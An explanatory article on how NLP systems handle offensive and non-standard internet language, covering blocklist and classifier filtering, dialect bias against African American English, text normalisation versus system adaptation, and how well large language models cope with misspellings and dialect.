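# Offensive and Non-Standard Language from the Internet in Natural Language Processing: Filtering, Normalising or Preserving It

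## What offensive and non-standard language is, and why people write it

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language, in tasks such as translation, search, abuse detection and conversation. NLP systems learn from text, much of it from the internet, where people swear, insult each other, write in dialect, invent abbreviations and spell words as they say them. Developers can filter such text out, normalise it by rewriting it in a standard form before further processing (so "dats why" becomes "that's why"), or preserve it as written, which means the system has to handle the original wording.

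Whether to filter, normalise or preserve language depends on what it is and why someone wrote it. The term "bad language" is too broad to guide that choice, because it covers a typing slip, a grammatical sentence in a dialect and a racist threat. Language is non-standard when its spelling, vocabulary or grammar departs from the edited written standard. Language is offensive when it is likely to insult, shock or demean someone, which depends on the audience as well as the words.

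### Kinds of offensive and non-standard language

| Kind | Example | Non-standard? | Offensive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | "rember" for "remember" | Yes | No |
| Abbreviation | "msg" for "message" | Yes | No |
| Dialect grammar | "I be tripping bruh" | Yes | No |
| Slang | "jawn", a Philadelphia word for almost any thing | Yes | No |
| Profanity | "a pain in the ass" | No | To some readers |
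| Respelled profanity | "4rseholes" | Yes | To some readers |
| Slur | the n-word, as an insult to a Black person | No | Yes |
| Reclaimed slur | the n-word with a final -a, between Black friends | Usually | Not to them |
| Hate speech without a swear word | "They should all be sent back", of an ethnic group | No | Yes |

Even the harmless kinds of non-standard language are easy to confuse. *Does Net-Speak Experience Interfere With the Processing of Standard Words?* lists both "rember" and "msg" as "textisms", though the first is a mistake and the second a deliberate abbreviation. Dialect grammar is neither a mistake nor an abbreviation. Most of the research on dialect in NLP concerns African American English (AAE), a variety with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, point out that not all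 African Americans speak it and that not all its speakers are African American. In AAE, "be" before a verb marks something that happens regularly, which linguists call habitual "be", so "I be tripping" does not mean the same as "I am tripping". Other AAE constructions leave out "is" ("he at home") or use "done" for a completed action. Some writers call the variety African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language. Researchers usually compare it with standard American English, the variety used in edited American text, which some authors prefer to call White Mainstream English.

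Offensive and non-standard language overlap widely because people who swear online also play with spelling, though a habitual "be" is harmless and a racist paragraph can be spelled correctly. The linguists Martin Schweinberger and Kate Burridge searched 1.7 billion words of web text from 20 English-speaking regions and found 597 forms of swear words, of which 201 were variants of a single word. Their account in Monash Lens, *201 ways to say 'f\*ck'*, puts vulgar words at 0.036% of all words in the American data, 0.025% in the British and 0.022% in the Australian. Yet between 12% and 13.3% of the American writers used at least one. These figures cover blogs, news and organisations' websites, but not social media. The gap between the share of words and the share of writers matters to anyone who builds a dataset by discarding whole documents over one word.

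Whether language offends also depends on the audience. Tourism Australia once used the line "So where the bloody hell are you" in a global campaign. According to the University of Queensland's *Global study finds Australians are third most prolific swearers* (2025), Canada banned the advertisement, Britain kept it off television and billboards, and Singapore censored it.

The term "non-standard" has a similar weakness because it assumes that people know a standard. Luxembourgish has an official spelling, last revised in 2019, but schools hardly teach it. In *Variation is the Norm*, Lutgen, Plum and colleagues (2026) describe how spelling in everyday Luxembourgish writing varies widely as a result. A tool that treats every departure from the official spelling as an error would correct much of what people write.

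### Where a builder has to choose

A language model is a program that learns to continue text by repeatedly predicting the next word in a very large collection called the pretraining corpus. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) count 365 million documents in one well-known corpus, C4, and 48.6 billion in another, FineWeb. Both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Nobody can read that much, so software makes the first decision about what to leave out.

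The crudest filtering software is a blocklist, a list of words whose presence causes a document's removal. The blocklist used to build C4 removes a disproportionate share of documents in AAE. A classifier is a less crude program that assigns texts to categories. Its makers usually train it on examples that people have labelled, and it gives each new text a score, often between 0 and 1. A toxicity classifier scores how rude, abusive or hateful a text looks, and what counts as toxic depends on who labelled the examples. A quality filter favours documents that resemble text its makers consider good, such as Wikipedia.

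Somebody has to choose the toxicity score above which a filter acts, called the threshold. Suppose a filter deletes every text that scores above 0.9. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduces the miss rate (the share of harmful texts that get through) but raises the false positive rate (the share of harmless texts that the filter flags). Reducing both rates requires a better classifier.

A builder who preserves offensive text in the corpus can still address it later through detoxification or a guard model. Detoxification is any method that makes a trained model produce less toxic text. A guard model is a second language model that labels the prompts or outputs of the first as safe or unsafe. When the task is to analyse what people have written, as in translation or opinion mining, the builder can normalise the input or adapt the system. A typical error in normalisation is over-normalisation,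 which means changing a word that should have stayed as it was. Domain adaptation leaves the text alone and changes the system, through training or design, to handle a kind of text it was not built for. Eisenstein (2013), in *What to do about bad language on the internet*, argued that both approaches rest on mistaken ideas about why people write as they do.

### Why people write this way

Eisenstein cites a survey of laypeople in which more than half agreed with four partial explanations for non-standard spelling online: it is faster, it has become the norm, people are unsure of the correct spelling, and they want to represent their own dialect or accent. He then compared the common explanations with the evidence.

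Ignorance of the standard language is a poor explanation for why people write non-standard language. Drouin and Davis found no significant difference in literacy scores between people who used non-standard vocabulary in text messages and people who did not. Tagliamonte and Denis found that students' instant messages combined formal and informal styles in a way that requires command of both. Tagliamonte's later *So sick or so cool?* (2016) compared 179,000 words of email, instant messages and texts by the same young North Americans, and also found that they moved between these styles without any decline in their grammar. The best-known non-standard forms are also less common than their reputation suggests. University of Toronto Magazine reported that "lol" made up about 0.2% of more than a million words of instant messages by 50 Canadian teenagers.

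Findings on children's spelling are more mixed. A review in *The Influence of Texting Language on Grammar and Executive Functions* found that most studies link children's use of texting language to better spelling and literacy, while some link it to worse. The studies collected in *Internet use predicts Chinese character spelling performance of junior high school students* variously report a positive relationship, a negative one or none. These are largely correlations, and children who spell well may simply enjoy bending the rules more. The evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that a person who writes "u" cannot write "you", but it does not show that texting improves spelling.

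The other popular explanation for shortened words is lack of space. Twitter, the source of most data in this field, allowed only 140 characters per message until November 2017. If the limit caused the shortenings, they should appear mostly in messages close to 140 characters. Using a million English tweets, Eisenstein compared the average length of messages containing a standard word with that of messages containing its short form.

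| Standard form | Average message length | Short form | Average message length |
|---|---|---|---|
| about | 88.9 | bout | 74.5 |
| going | 82.7 | goin | 72.2 |
| with | 87.9 | wit | 78.8 |
| know | 86.1 | kno | 78.4 |
| your / you're | 85.1 / 90.0 | ur | 81.9 |

In every comparison, messages with the short form are shorter by much more than the one or two characters it saves. People who write "bout" mostly have room for the full word within the character limit. However, casual messages may be both shorter and more heavily abbreviated, which would hide some of the limit's effect.

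Twitter's doubling of the character limit to 280 allowed a better test. Gligorić, Anderson and West (2018), in *How Constraints Affect Content*, compared tweets of 136 to 140 characters from before and after the change, taking equal numbers from each user. Writers had probably shortened the earlier tweets to fit, which the new limit made unnecessary. Abbreviations fell from 0.17 to 0.13 per tweet, but stayed at 0.12 in tweets of 91 to 100 characters, which the old limit had not constrained. Boot, Tjong Kim Sang and colleagues (2019), in *How character limit affects language usage in tweets*, found a change in the same direction in 1.5 million Dutch tweets. The old limit did therefore increase abbreviation, and Eisenstein's test understated its effect. But about three-quarters of the abbreviations in the 136-to-140-character English tweets remained after the change, and only 9% of English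 tweets had reached exactly 140 characters under the old limit, according to *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change* (2022).

The remaining reasons are mostly social. Some forms convey what a face or tone of voice would in speech. For example, "lol" can soften a remark, and stretching a word ("coooolllllll") signals feeling. The device also matters, since iPhone users wrote more contractions than BlackBerry users. Many forms belong to particular places and groups. "Hella" and "jawn" are regional words that people already spoke, and "finna" transcribes a spoken form of "fixing to". The abbreviation "ctfu" began online but also developed strong regional and social ties. Eisenstein interprets much of this as identity work, in which writers use a form to show who they are, whom they side with or whose rules they reject. He also points to stance, the attitude a writer takes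 to the topic and the reader. The basketball player Shaquille O'Neal could surely have written his tweet "dats why pluto is pluto" in standard English, but he would have sounded like a schoolteacher.

For decades, NLP researchers trained and tested their tools on the Penn Treebank, a collection of professionally written news from 1989, when minorities made up 7.5% of the American print journalism workforce. Some of the language these tools treat as non-standard is therefore just the language of people who were underrepresented in newsrooms.

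### What swearing does besides insult

Profanity has similar social uses. *The power of swearing* (Stapleton, Beers Fägersten and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research from linguistics, psychology and neuroscience and found that people swear to express emotion (including joy), to stress a point, to be funny and to mark membership of a group. Among friends, swearing can signal trust because it is taboo in most settings. Some experiments found that readers judged a statement more believable when it contained swear words, but other studies, particularly of professional settings, found the reverse. Swearing also dulls pain. Volunteers kept a hand in ice water longer while repeating a swear word than while repeating a neutral one. Profanity can still do harm, because listeners may hear hostility in a swear word that the speaker did not aim at anyone.

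Most of the vulgar words studied in *Why Swear?* were not used aggressively. Holgate, Cachola and colleagues (2018) collected 7,800 tweets by American users, all containing vulgar words, and seven people labelled the purpose of each of the 8,524 vulgar words in them. The most common purpose was emphasis (29.8%), followed by expressing the writer's own emotion (24.8%), mere manner of speaking (17.0%), aggression (15.2%) and signalling group identity (4.7%). Another 8.2% were not vulgar in use, such as those in film titles and names. The same word could serve different purposes. For example, "ass" was aggressive in 116 of its 747 occurrences.

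The labellers agreed only moderately. For words whose final label was group identity, labellers chose aggression in 17% of their individual judgements. Reclaimed slurs, words that demean a group but that its own members use in solidarity, are easy to mislabel in this way. In these tweets, the n-word with a final -a signalled group identity in 85.7% of its uses, but a labeller who sees one tweet and knows nothing about its author may well take it for abuse.

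A message can be aggressive without containing profanity. *Determination of the Internet Anonymity Influence on the Level of Aggression* (2015) analysed 2,656 messages on an anonymous Russian forum and found 333 that were aggressive, with or without swear words. Another 218 contained profanity used for friendly or other unaggressive purposes. A filter that treated profanity and aggression as the same thing would have removed all 218 and missed the aggressive messages without swear words.

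### How researchers find dialect at scale

To test whether a filter or classifier treats dialect writers worse, researchers need a lot of dialect text, but tweets don't come labelled by dialect. Searching for known dialect words finds only the usage researchers already expect. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built what has become the standard workaround, a dialect-alignment model, which estimates statistically how closely a text resembles the language of a demographic group.

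They started from an archive of public tweets from 2013 and kept those with a location in the United States. They dropped retweets, messages with links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers to concentrate on ordinary conversation. That left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users. For each tweet they looked up the census blockgroup, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and noted what share of its residents were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. They averaged these shares over each user's tweets to get four numbers that roughly describe the neighbourhoods where that person writes.

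The model links each of the four groups to a list of word probabilities. It treats a message as a mixture, in which every word comes from one of the four lists. At the start nobody knows which word belongs to which list, so the program guesses and then revises the guesses one word at a time, for 300 passes through the data. The probability of assigning a word *w*, in message *m* by user *u*, to group *k* is

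$$p(k) \propto \frac{N_{wk} + \beta/V}{N_k + \beta} \times \frac{N_{mk} + \alpha\,\pi_{uk}}{N_m + \alpha}$$

*N* denotes counts from the current guesses, excluding the word under revision: how often *w* is in group *k*'s list, how many words that list has in total, how many of this message's words are in it, and how long the message is. *V* is the size of the vocabulary, β is a smoothing constant, and π is group *k*'s share of the user's neighbourhoods. The left-hand fraction is large when the word is typical of the group across all messages, and the right-hand fraction is large when many of the message's other words are in the group's list or the group's share of the neighbourhoods is high. A message's score for a group is the share of its words that are finally assigned to that group's list.

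Blodgett and colleagues set α to 10, which gives the neighbourhood about the same weight as ten words of text, and tweets in their samples averaged 9.4 words or symbols. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) acknowledge in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* that a message can therefore score high because of where its author lives or because of what it says. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can also score low if its words are associated with other groups. For text without a location, the model can start with equal shares for each group and use only the words.

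The results look sound on tweets. The study compared 830,000 tweets from users whose language was at least 80% African American-aligned with 7.3 million white-aligned tweets. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as frequent in the African American-aligned set. Of 31 spellings that earlier studies had tied to AAE pronunciation, 30 leaned the expected way, including "iont" (I don't) and "talmbout" (talking about). The exception, "brotha", is now in general use. White-aligned tweets also contained many non-standard words. A large dictionary lacked 58.2% of the most strongly white-aligned words, compared with 79.1% of the most strongly African American-aligned ones. Unexpectedly, AAE grammar became more frequent as African American-alignment scores rose, peaked between 0.7 and 0.8, and then declined. A suggested explanation is that the highest-scoring messages were shorter.

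Researchers have since applied the model far beyond Twitter, where the oddity becomes a serious fault. Deas and colleagues asked three native AAE speakers trained in linguistics to judge 1,054 texts that the model had selected from C4.

| Model's AAE score | C4 documents | Share in which native speakers found AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
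| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

Through most of the table, the model was right less often as its confidence rose, though the top band is small, so its exact figure is uncertain. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The model counts words and ignores their order, so a page of rappers' names can score higher than a conversation that mixes AAE grammar with ordinary English words. A stricter threshold, the usual remedy for a noisy classifier, makes the results worse here. Earlier studies commonly used 0.8, which keeps 1,042 of these 60,204 documents, and fewer than a third of the judged texts in that range had any AAE features.

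The judges thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they saw AAE features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to have been written by a human, and others came from companies using the style for marketing. The model had also selected texts in Hawaiian Creole, a different variety that shares some features with AAE.

The model remains a fair proxy for AAE on tweets, which it was fitted to. When a study uses it on web pages, "AAE" means text with many words that were common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods in 2013. If a filter removes more of this text than of other text, the removed text will include lists of song titles as well as dialect.

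## Deciding whether to rewrite the text or adapt the system

Anyone building a system to translate tweets or measure opinion in them cannot discard the non-standard ones, so they must choose between normalising the text and adapting the system. The choice became pressing around 2011, when researchers ran standard NLP tools on tweets and got poor results.

Those tools had been trained on edited news. One basic tool, the part-of-speech tagger, labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Eisenstein reported that the accuracy of a widely used tagger fell from 97% on the Wall Street Journal to 85% on Twitter. For a program that picks out the names of people, places and organisations, a combined score for missed and false names fell from 86% to 44%. Both programs are long out of date, but their failures shaped the debate over whether to rewrite the text or adapt the system.

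Tagging errors also cause errors in later steps. Foster, Çetinoğlu and colleagues (2011), in *#hardtoparse*, marked up the grammar of 519 sentences from tweets by hand. They used about half of them to test a parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence relate to each other. The parser got 67.3% of the relations right, compared with 88.0% on news. With hand-corrected tags instead of the tagger's output, it got 78.3% right, so tagging errors accounted for about half of the gap.

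### The case for normalising

A single rewriting step at the start can serve every later tool. Without it, a builder who runs a tagger, a parser and a translation system would need suitable training data for each. In *MultiLexNorm*, van der Goot, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) recommend normalisation for this reason, to make text more uniform before analysis. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, add that a separate correction step is easy to inspect and replace. It also works with commercial systems that a builder cannot retrain.

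Spelling caused only some of the tagging errors on Twitter. In the tweets that Foster and colleagues tested, 16.6% of the words were missing from the tagger's vocabulary, compared with 2.8% in news. Yet these unknown words made up only 53.2% of the words it mistagged. In the tweet "i heart beltran", the tagger labelled "heart" as a noun. A normaliser could capitalise the name, but "heart" is already spelled correctly. The tagger got it wrong because news writers seldom use it as a verb.

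### The case against normalising

Normalisation requires a norm, and Eisenstein doubted that anyone could specify it. "Dats why" clearly becomes "that's why", but "flvr" could become "flavor" or "flavour". A dataset by Han and Baldwin, which many researchers used to train and test normalisers, changes "ain" to "ain't" rather than "isn't", although "ain't" never appears in the Penn Treebank. A normaliser that followed the dataset perfectly would therefore still produce words absent from the training data of news-trained tools. The dataset also allows only one word to replace one word. It leaves "imma" (I'm going to), "hella", "jawn" and the "wtf" in "wtf is the matter with you" unchanged. Eisenstein thought the result looked hardly easier to parse than the original, though he did not measure this.

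Rewriting can also change what a message means. The comedian Sarah Silverman once tweeted "ya ur website suxx bro". If a normaliser changes "bro" to "brother", readers might think she is addressing a sibling or a monk. The change also removes the joke, which depends on the sort of person who ends sentences with "bro".

*On learning and representing social meaning in NLP* (Nguyen, Rosseel and Grieve, 2021) makes this objection more generally. It distinguishes referential meaning, the thing or event that a sentence describes, from social meaning, what the choice of words and spellings conveys about the writer. "How are you doing?", "How are you doin?" and "How are you doinggg?" have the same referential meaning but different social meanings. Social meaning also depends on who is speaking. In one experiment the paper cites, listeners found a speaker knowledgeable for pronouncing the full "-ing"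 if they believed he was a professor, and for dropping the "g" if they believed he was an experienced professional. Once a normaliser has replaced "doin" with "doing", no later tool can recover the social meaning of the original spelling.

Adapting the system can lose the same social signals as rewriting the text. Language models represent each word as a long list of numbers, and some developers train models to give a variant spelling nearly the same numbers as the standard one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this makes a model more robust but discards those signals. They limit their claim to tasks where social meaning matters, such as conversation and abuse detection. Treating "doin" and "doing" alike does little harm in a program that counts reports of power cuts.

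Rewriting a text can change the result of sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes 17,479 AAE tweets that a Gemini model rewrote in standard American English. Six other models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then labelled the sentiment of both versions. The two labels differed for 15% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the model. The study's purpose was to expose dialect bias, but rewriting AAE in standard English is also a form of normalisation, so these figures give a rough measure of how often normalising first would change the label.

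Some of those changes may come from poor rewriting. To check this, the researchers had the Gemini model translate the standard versions back into AAE. They compared labels only where the round trip had left the sentiment label unchanged and native speakers found the result natural. For one model, Gemma 3, agreement between the AAE and standard versions rose only from 84.9% to 86.6%, so translation errors explain little of its inconsistency. The comparison does not show which label was right. A model trained mostly on standard English might well judge the rewritten tweet more accurately.

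Many varieties have no agreed standard to normalise to, an objection Lutgen and colleagues raise about dialects in general. Swiss German, for instance, has no standard spelling, and rewriting it in standard German amounts to translating it into another variety. Normalisation brought no clear benefit even in Luxembourgish, which has an official spelling. An automatic normaliser changed more than a quarter of the words in a set of online news comments. A model trained and tested on the normalised comments scored 64.4 out of 100 at comment moderation, compared with 64.0 for one trained and tested on the originals. That difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

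Eisenstein's final objection is political. He argued that software that works best on standard forms promotes them over the forms that disempowered groups prefer. This is persuasive for tools that visibly correct people, such as a phone keyboard, but weaker for a normaliser inside a translation system, because the writer never sees the normalised text. A tool that fails on AAE serves its speakers no better, and they gain if normalising gets them a better translation. Eisenstein offered no evidence on whether hidden normalisation affects how people write.

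### Keeping the original beside the rewritten text

The builder can avoid much of this damage by storing both the original text and the normalised version. Scholars of medieval manuscripts have had to consider this because scribes abbreviated heavily and spelled as they liked. Some software transcribes a page and expands the abbreviations in a single step, so a reader cannot tell whether an odd word comes from a misread letter or a wrong expansion. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (Clérice, Bawden and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one program to transcribe the page with its abbreviations intact and a second to produce a normalised version alongside it.

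They cite errors by single-step systems, including one that expanded "dia" to "diaconus" (deacon) where the text meant "diabolus" (devil). Others, working on birth certificates, invented middle names for people who had none. A reader with both versions can catch such mistakes. Under the guidelines of Clérice and colleagues, an abbreviation is also left unexpanded when the context does not settle its meaning. In a medical text, "G. dixit" can safely become "Galenus dixit" (Galen said), but the "S." in "S. Parisiensis" is kept because it might be Stephanus or Severinus.

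The same arrangement would suit social media. A search engine could match a query against the normalised text and display the original, and a sentiment classifier could take both as input. This answers the objection that normalisation destroys information, as long as the tool that needs the information receives the original. Storing the original tweet does not help a classifier that receives only the normalised version.

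### How to adapt the system

The most direct way to adapt a system to a new domain is to have people label text from that domain and train on it. Researchers did this for tweets, with labelling schemes designed for them, but it is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to have a program label the text. Foster and colleagues collected 1.4 million unlabelled sentences from tweets. They used some of them to adapt a slow, accurate parser to Twitter, ran it on others, and then trained their faster parser on a mixture of the slow parser's output and the original news text. They had to retrain the tagger in the same way. Accuracy rose from 67.3% to 71.9% without anyone labelling a tweet for training. This recovered less than a quarter of the accuracy the parser had lost in moving from news to Twitter, partly because it had also learned the slower parser's mistakes.

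The same idea works for translation. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021) compared adaptation with correction on 2,223 Czech sentences typed by users of a translation website. A system trained on a mixture that included text with errors did much better on the sentences as typed than one trained only on clean text, and only slightly worse on hand-corrected versions. Putting a grammar corrector in front of the clean-trained system helped but did not close the gap. Because the test concerns errors more than dialect or slang, it should have suited the corrector.

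Builders can also adapt tokenisation, the step in which a language model splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one piece, while an unfamiliar spelling breaks into several. Peters and Martins replaced one letter in every English word with its neighbour on the keyboard, which raised the average from 1.25 pieces per word to 2.71 with the tokeniser of one older translation system. The model then has to interpret a longer sequence of fragments that it has rarely seen together. A builder can avoid this by having the model process single characters or bytes, so that "kno" differs from "know" by one unit. Such models are slower because their sequences are much longer, and the evidence that they handle variation better is mixed.

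Another approach is to train on several varieties at once. Lutgen and colleagues tested this in Luxembourgish with a small language model called LuxemBERT. They made non-standard copies of datasets in standard spelling by replacing words with variants that users had typed into a spell-checking website, in proportion to how often people used each variant. This changed 78% of the words in a dataset for recognising users' intent and 66% in one for part-of-speech tagging. They then trained the model on the standard version, the non-standard version or both.

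| Training text | Intent, standard test | Intent, non-standard test | Tagging, standard test | Tagging, non-standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.0 | 46.5 | 87.5 | 75.7 |
| Non-standard | 44.9 | 47.7 | 86.9 | 83.0 |
| Both | 68.6 | 65.8 | 87.6 | 83.0 |

*Scores out of 100; higher is better.*

Training on both gave the best or equal best score in every column. The large gains on intent need some caution, since the combined set has twice as many sentences as either copy, and a small model may have benefited from the extra data alone. The tagging results are easier to interpret. Training on both matched the specialist model on non-standard text and did not lower performance on standard text. This may not hold elsewhere, as *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* warns that adding dialect to the training data can reduce accuracy on standard English.

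### What adaptation cannot fix

Domain adaptation assumes that the target texts form a coherent domain. Eisenstein, who co-wrote a paper on part-of-speech tagging for Twitter, conceded that its title described an impossible task. Twitter contains dozens of languages, and its English ranges from hashtag jokes to announcements by the British monarchy. A system adapted to the typical tweet will do better on average but still fail on many kinds of language.

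To measure how varied Twitter was, he took pairs of adjacent words from one collection of text and counted how many never occurred in another. Of the word pairs in a sample of tweets from June 2011, 63.9% were missing from the Penn Treebank and 47.1% from a set of political blog posts. Between two random samples of tweets from the same month, the figure was 27.8%. It rose to 33.4% between the most dissimilar types of tweet he compared, those that began with a hashtag and those that began with a username. By this measure, tweets resembled each other much more than they resembled news, so adapting from news to Twitter was worthwhile. But a dialect that few users write hardly affects such an average, and its writers may gain little from the adaptation.

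Eisenstein used the same method to show that language also changes over time, comparing tweets from different months between 2010 and 2012. When the samples were one month apart, 24.4% of word pairs were unseen, and the share rose to a maximum of 25.2% as the gap grew. With names excluded, it rose similarly, from 21.3% to 22.0%, so new names in the news did not cause the increase. He concluded that labelling more data would never solve the problem, since any fixed system would get worse with time.

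The rise is in the expected direction, but 0.8 percentage points is small. The share of unseen pairs rose slightly more within a single day, from 24.2% at a gap of one hour to 25.1% at longer gaps, presumably because different people post at different times. Eisenstein also measured vocabulary, not the accuracy of any tool. His figures are a good reason to retest an adapted system from time to time, but they don't show how quickly it will fail.

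### How far large language models have changed the choice

Large language models are trained on so much web text, including a great deal of non-standard writing, that their developers have in effect done some domain adaptation without intending to. In *RoCS-MT*, Bawden and Sagot (2023) tested translation systems on English Reddit comments chosen for their non-standard language. GPT-4 clearly performed best, but they cautioned that it might have been trained on the same comments or similar ones. Clérice and colleagues likewise wonder whether such models are robust or were just trained on enough examples of the common variants. The distinction makes little practical difference to a developer who needs a translation of "u", but it matters for new slang and for dialects that few people write online.

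Peters and Martins measured the change more systematically. They took clean sentences, swapped two adjacent letters in a growing share of the words, and fitted a straight line to the falling translation scores. The slope estimates how many points a system would lose if every word were altered. They also translated real Reddit posts, with and without running a spelling corrector first, and further trained the two older systems on professionally translated Reddit posts. The scores below are for English into French on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality on which higher is better.

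| System | Parameters | Clean text | Points lost with letters swapped in every word | Reddit, as written | Reddit, corrected first | Reddit, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 233 million | 87.7 | 71.0 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 79.4 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.1 | 21.8 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.8 | 18.7 | 80.7 | 79.3 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Undisclosed | 88.8 | 4.5 | 81.3 | 80.2 | Not tested |

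The four systems perform almost equally well on clean text. When letters are scrambled, OPUS's performance drops drastically, while that of GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, barely drops. Size does not fully explain the difference, because another multilingual system with 1.2 billion parameters is nearly as fragile as OPUS, while a version of NLLB of about the same size is not.

Correcting the Reddit posts before translation made every system's output worse. Only about 2% of the English words were misspelled, so the corrector had few errors to fix and a lot of correct text it could damage. With Tower, correction improved the translation of 29.2% of the posts and harmed 34.5%. The corrector was trained on other kinds of text, and one trained on Reddit might have done better. But further training of the translation systems beat correction even when the researchers chose, with hindsight,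 the best of the uncorrected translation and two corrected ones for each post. Correction helped when the text was very noisy and the system was weak. When at least half the words had artificial errors, it raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points.

A perfect normaliser would also help less than it once did. Peters and Martins translated social media posts, mostly tweets, into German, once as written and once after people had normalised them. Normalising improved the estimated quality of the translations by 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5.

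These scores favour standard output, however, because the software that estimated quality compared each translation with the normalised post. Finding a German equivalent for the slang would earn a translation no credit. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) examined the instructions given to human translators for four datasets and found five ways to treat a non-standard form: normalise it, copy it, transfer it to an equivalent in the other language, omit it or censor it. Whether a translation is good depends on which of these the builder wants. A model may look robust because it understands "doinggg" and translates it as plain "doing", but it is still normalising the text internally, where nobody can inspect the step or switch it off.

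Dialect is also harder for these models than misspelling. In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite the questions of 12 standard tests in AAE and in Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean English. They gave the questions to five models, asking once for a direct answer and once for step-by-step reasoning. These are some of the results for DeepSeek-v3 in AAE.

| Task | Standard, direct | AAE, direct | Standard, step by step | AAE, step by step |
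|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 91.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 90.1% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 90.0% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| School mathematics | 89.5% | 60.9% | 90.3% | 84.1% |
| Formal logic | 73.6% | 62.3% | 74.2% | 63.6% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 81.7% | 54.8% | 88.4% | 51.6% |

The drop in scores caused by dialect ranges from zero to more than 30 points. Step-by-step reasoning recovers most of the loss in mathematics, which suggests that the model could interpret the questions but made errors when it answered immediately. Step-by-step reasoning does not help with logic or pronouns.

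The exact sizes of these gaps are unreliable. Gupta and colleagues discarded rewrites that stayed close to the original, so the test contains only heavily altered questions. Some may no longer work as questions, since rephrasing can easily break a puzzle about a pronoun. Native speakers rated the rewrites highly, but they judged a sample of only 120. There is also a bias in the other direction, since AAE that a program has generated from standard English tends to understate the difficulty of real AAE, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. All five models date from 2024 and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the results are better evidence of which tasks to check than of how a current model would score.

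For a builder with English text and a recent large model, it now makes sense to start with the text as people wrote it. The builder should add a normalising step only if it improves results on their own task, and should test this separately on dialect, since a model that handles typing errors well may still handle AAE grammar poorly.

For smaller languages, the choice between normalising the text and adapting the system is still open. Clérice and colleagues doubt that the robustness of large models extends to languages with little text online, whose variants are less likely to appear in the training data. Lutgen and colleagues cite a survey in which German dialect speakers were more interested in tools that accept dialect as input than in tools that write it. A tool could accept dialect by normalising it behind the scenes, but only if the dialect has a good normaliser, and building one takes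 much the same examples of dialect writing as adapting the system would.

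## Normalising text and checking that it helps

Most words in a tweet need no normalising. In one widely used set of English tweets, annotators changed only 6.9% of the words. A program that corrected all of those but also changed one in ten of the other words would leave the text with more wrong words than it had before.

### How a normaliser works

A normaliser has to find the words that need changing, propose replacements, choose one that fits the context, and leave everything else unchanged. The fragment "lmao kause I kan" shows how this can go wrong. It comes from *Normalization and Parsing Algorithms for Uncertain Input* (van der Goot, 2019), a thesis that presents a normaliser called MoNoise.

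MoNoise collects candidates for each word from three main sources. A spelling checker supplies words that differ by a few letters, which covers typing slips. A list of replacements from the training data covers common slang. Word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, can supply "people" for "ppl", which a spelling checker might miss. The original word is also a candidate, so the program can leave it unchanged.

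A classifier then estimates the probability that each candidate is right, based partly on how often the candidate appears next to the neighbouring words in Wikipedia and in tweets. For "kause", the probability was 0.53 for "cause", 0.11 for the original "kause" and 0.04 for "because". For "kan", it was 0.43 for the original and 0.27 for "can". The output was therefore "lmao cause I kan", although the right answers, "because" and "can", were both among the candidates.

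The same form can need different treatment depending on its context. "Wit" is a standard English word, but in "I will come wit you" it should be changed to "with". The guidelines in *English Normalization*, written for a research corpus, expand "prob" to "probably" or "problem" depending on the sentence. Many people also mix languages within a message. In one Indonesian-English tweet, "ak" stands for "aku" (I), but an English normaliser would probably change it to "ok" (van der Goot and Çetinoğlu, 2021, *Lexical Normalization for Code-switched Data and its Effect on POS Tagging*).

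### Scoring a normaliser

The usual measure is the error reduction rate, which subtracts the damage from the repairs:

$$\text{error reduction rate} = \frac{\text{words corrected} - \text{good words spoiled}}{\text{words that needed changing}}$$

Suppose 69 words in a 1,000-word sample need changing, and a normaliser corrects 55 of them but spoils 6 words that were fine. Its error reduction rate is (55 − 6)/69, or 71%. Plain accuracy is less informative, because 931 of the 1,000 words are right before normalisation and the normaliser only raises that to 980.

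A score of zero means that the text has as many wrong words as before. A negative score means that it has more, so the builder would do better without the normaliser. If another normaliser corrected 20 words in the same sample and spoiled 30, it would score −10/69, or −14%.

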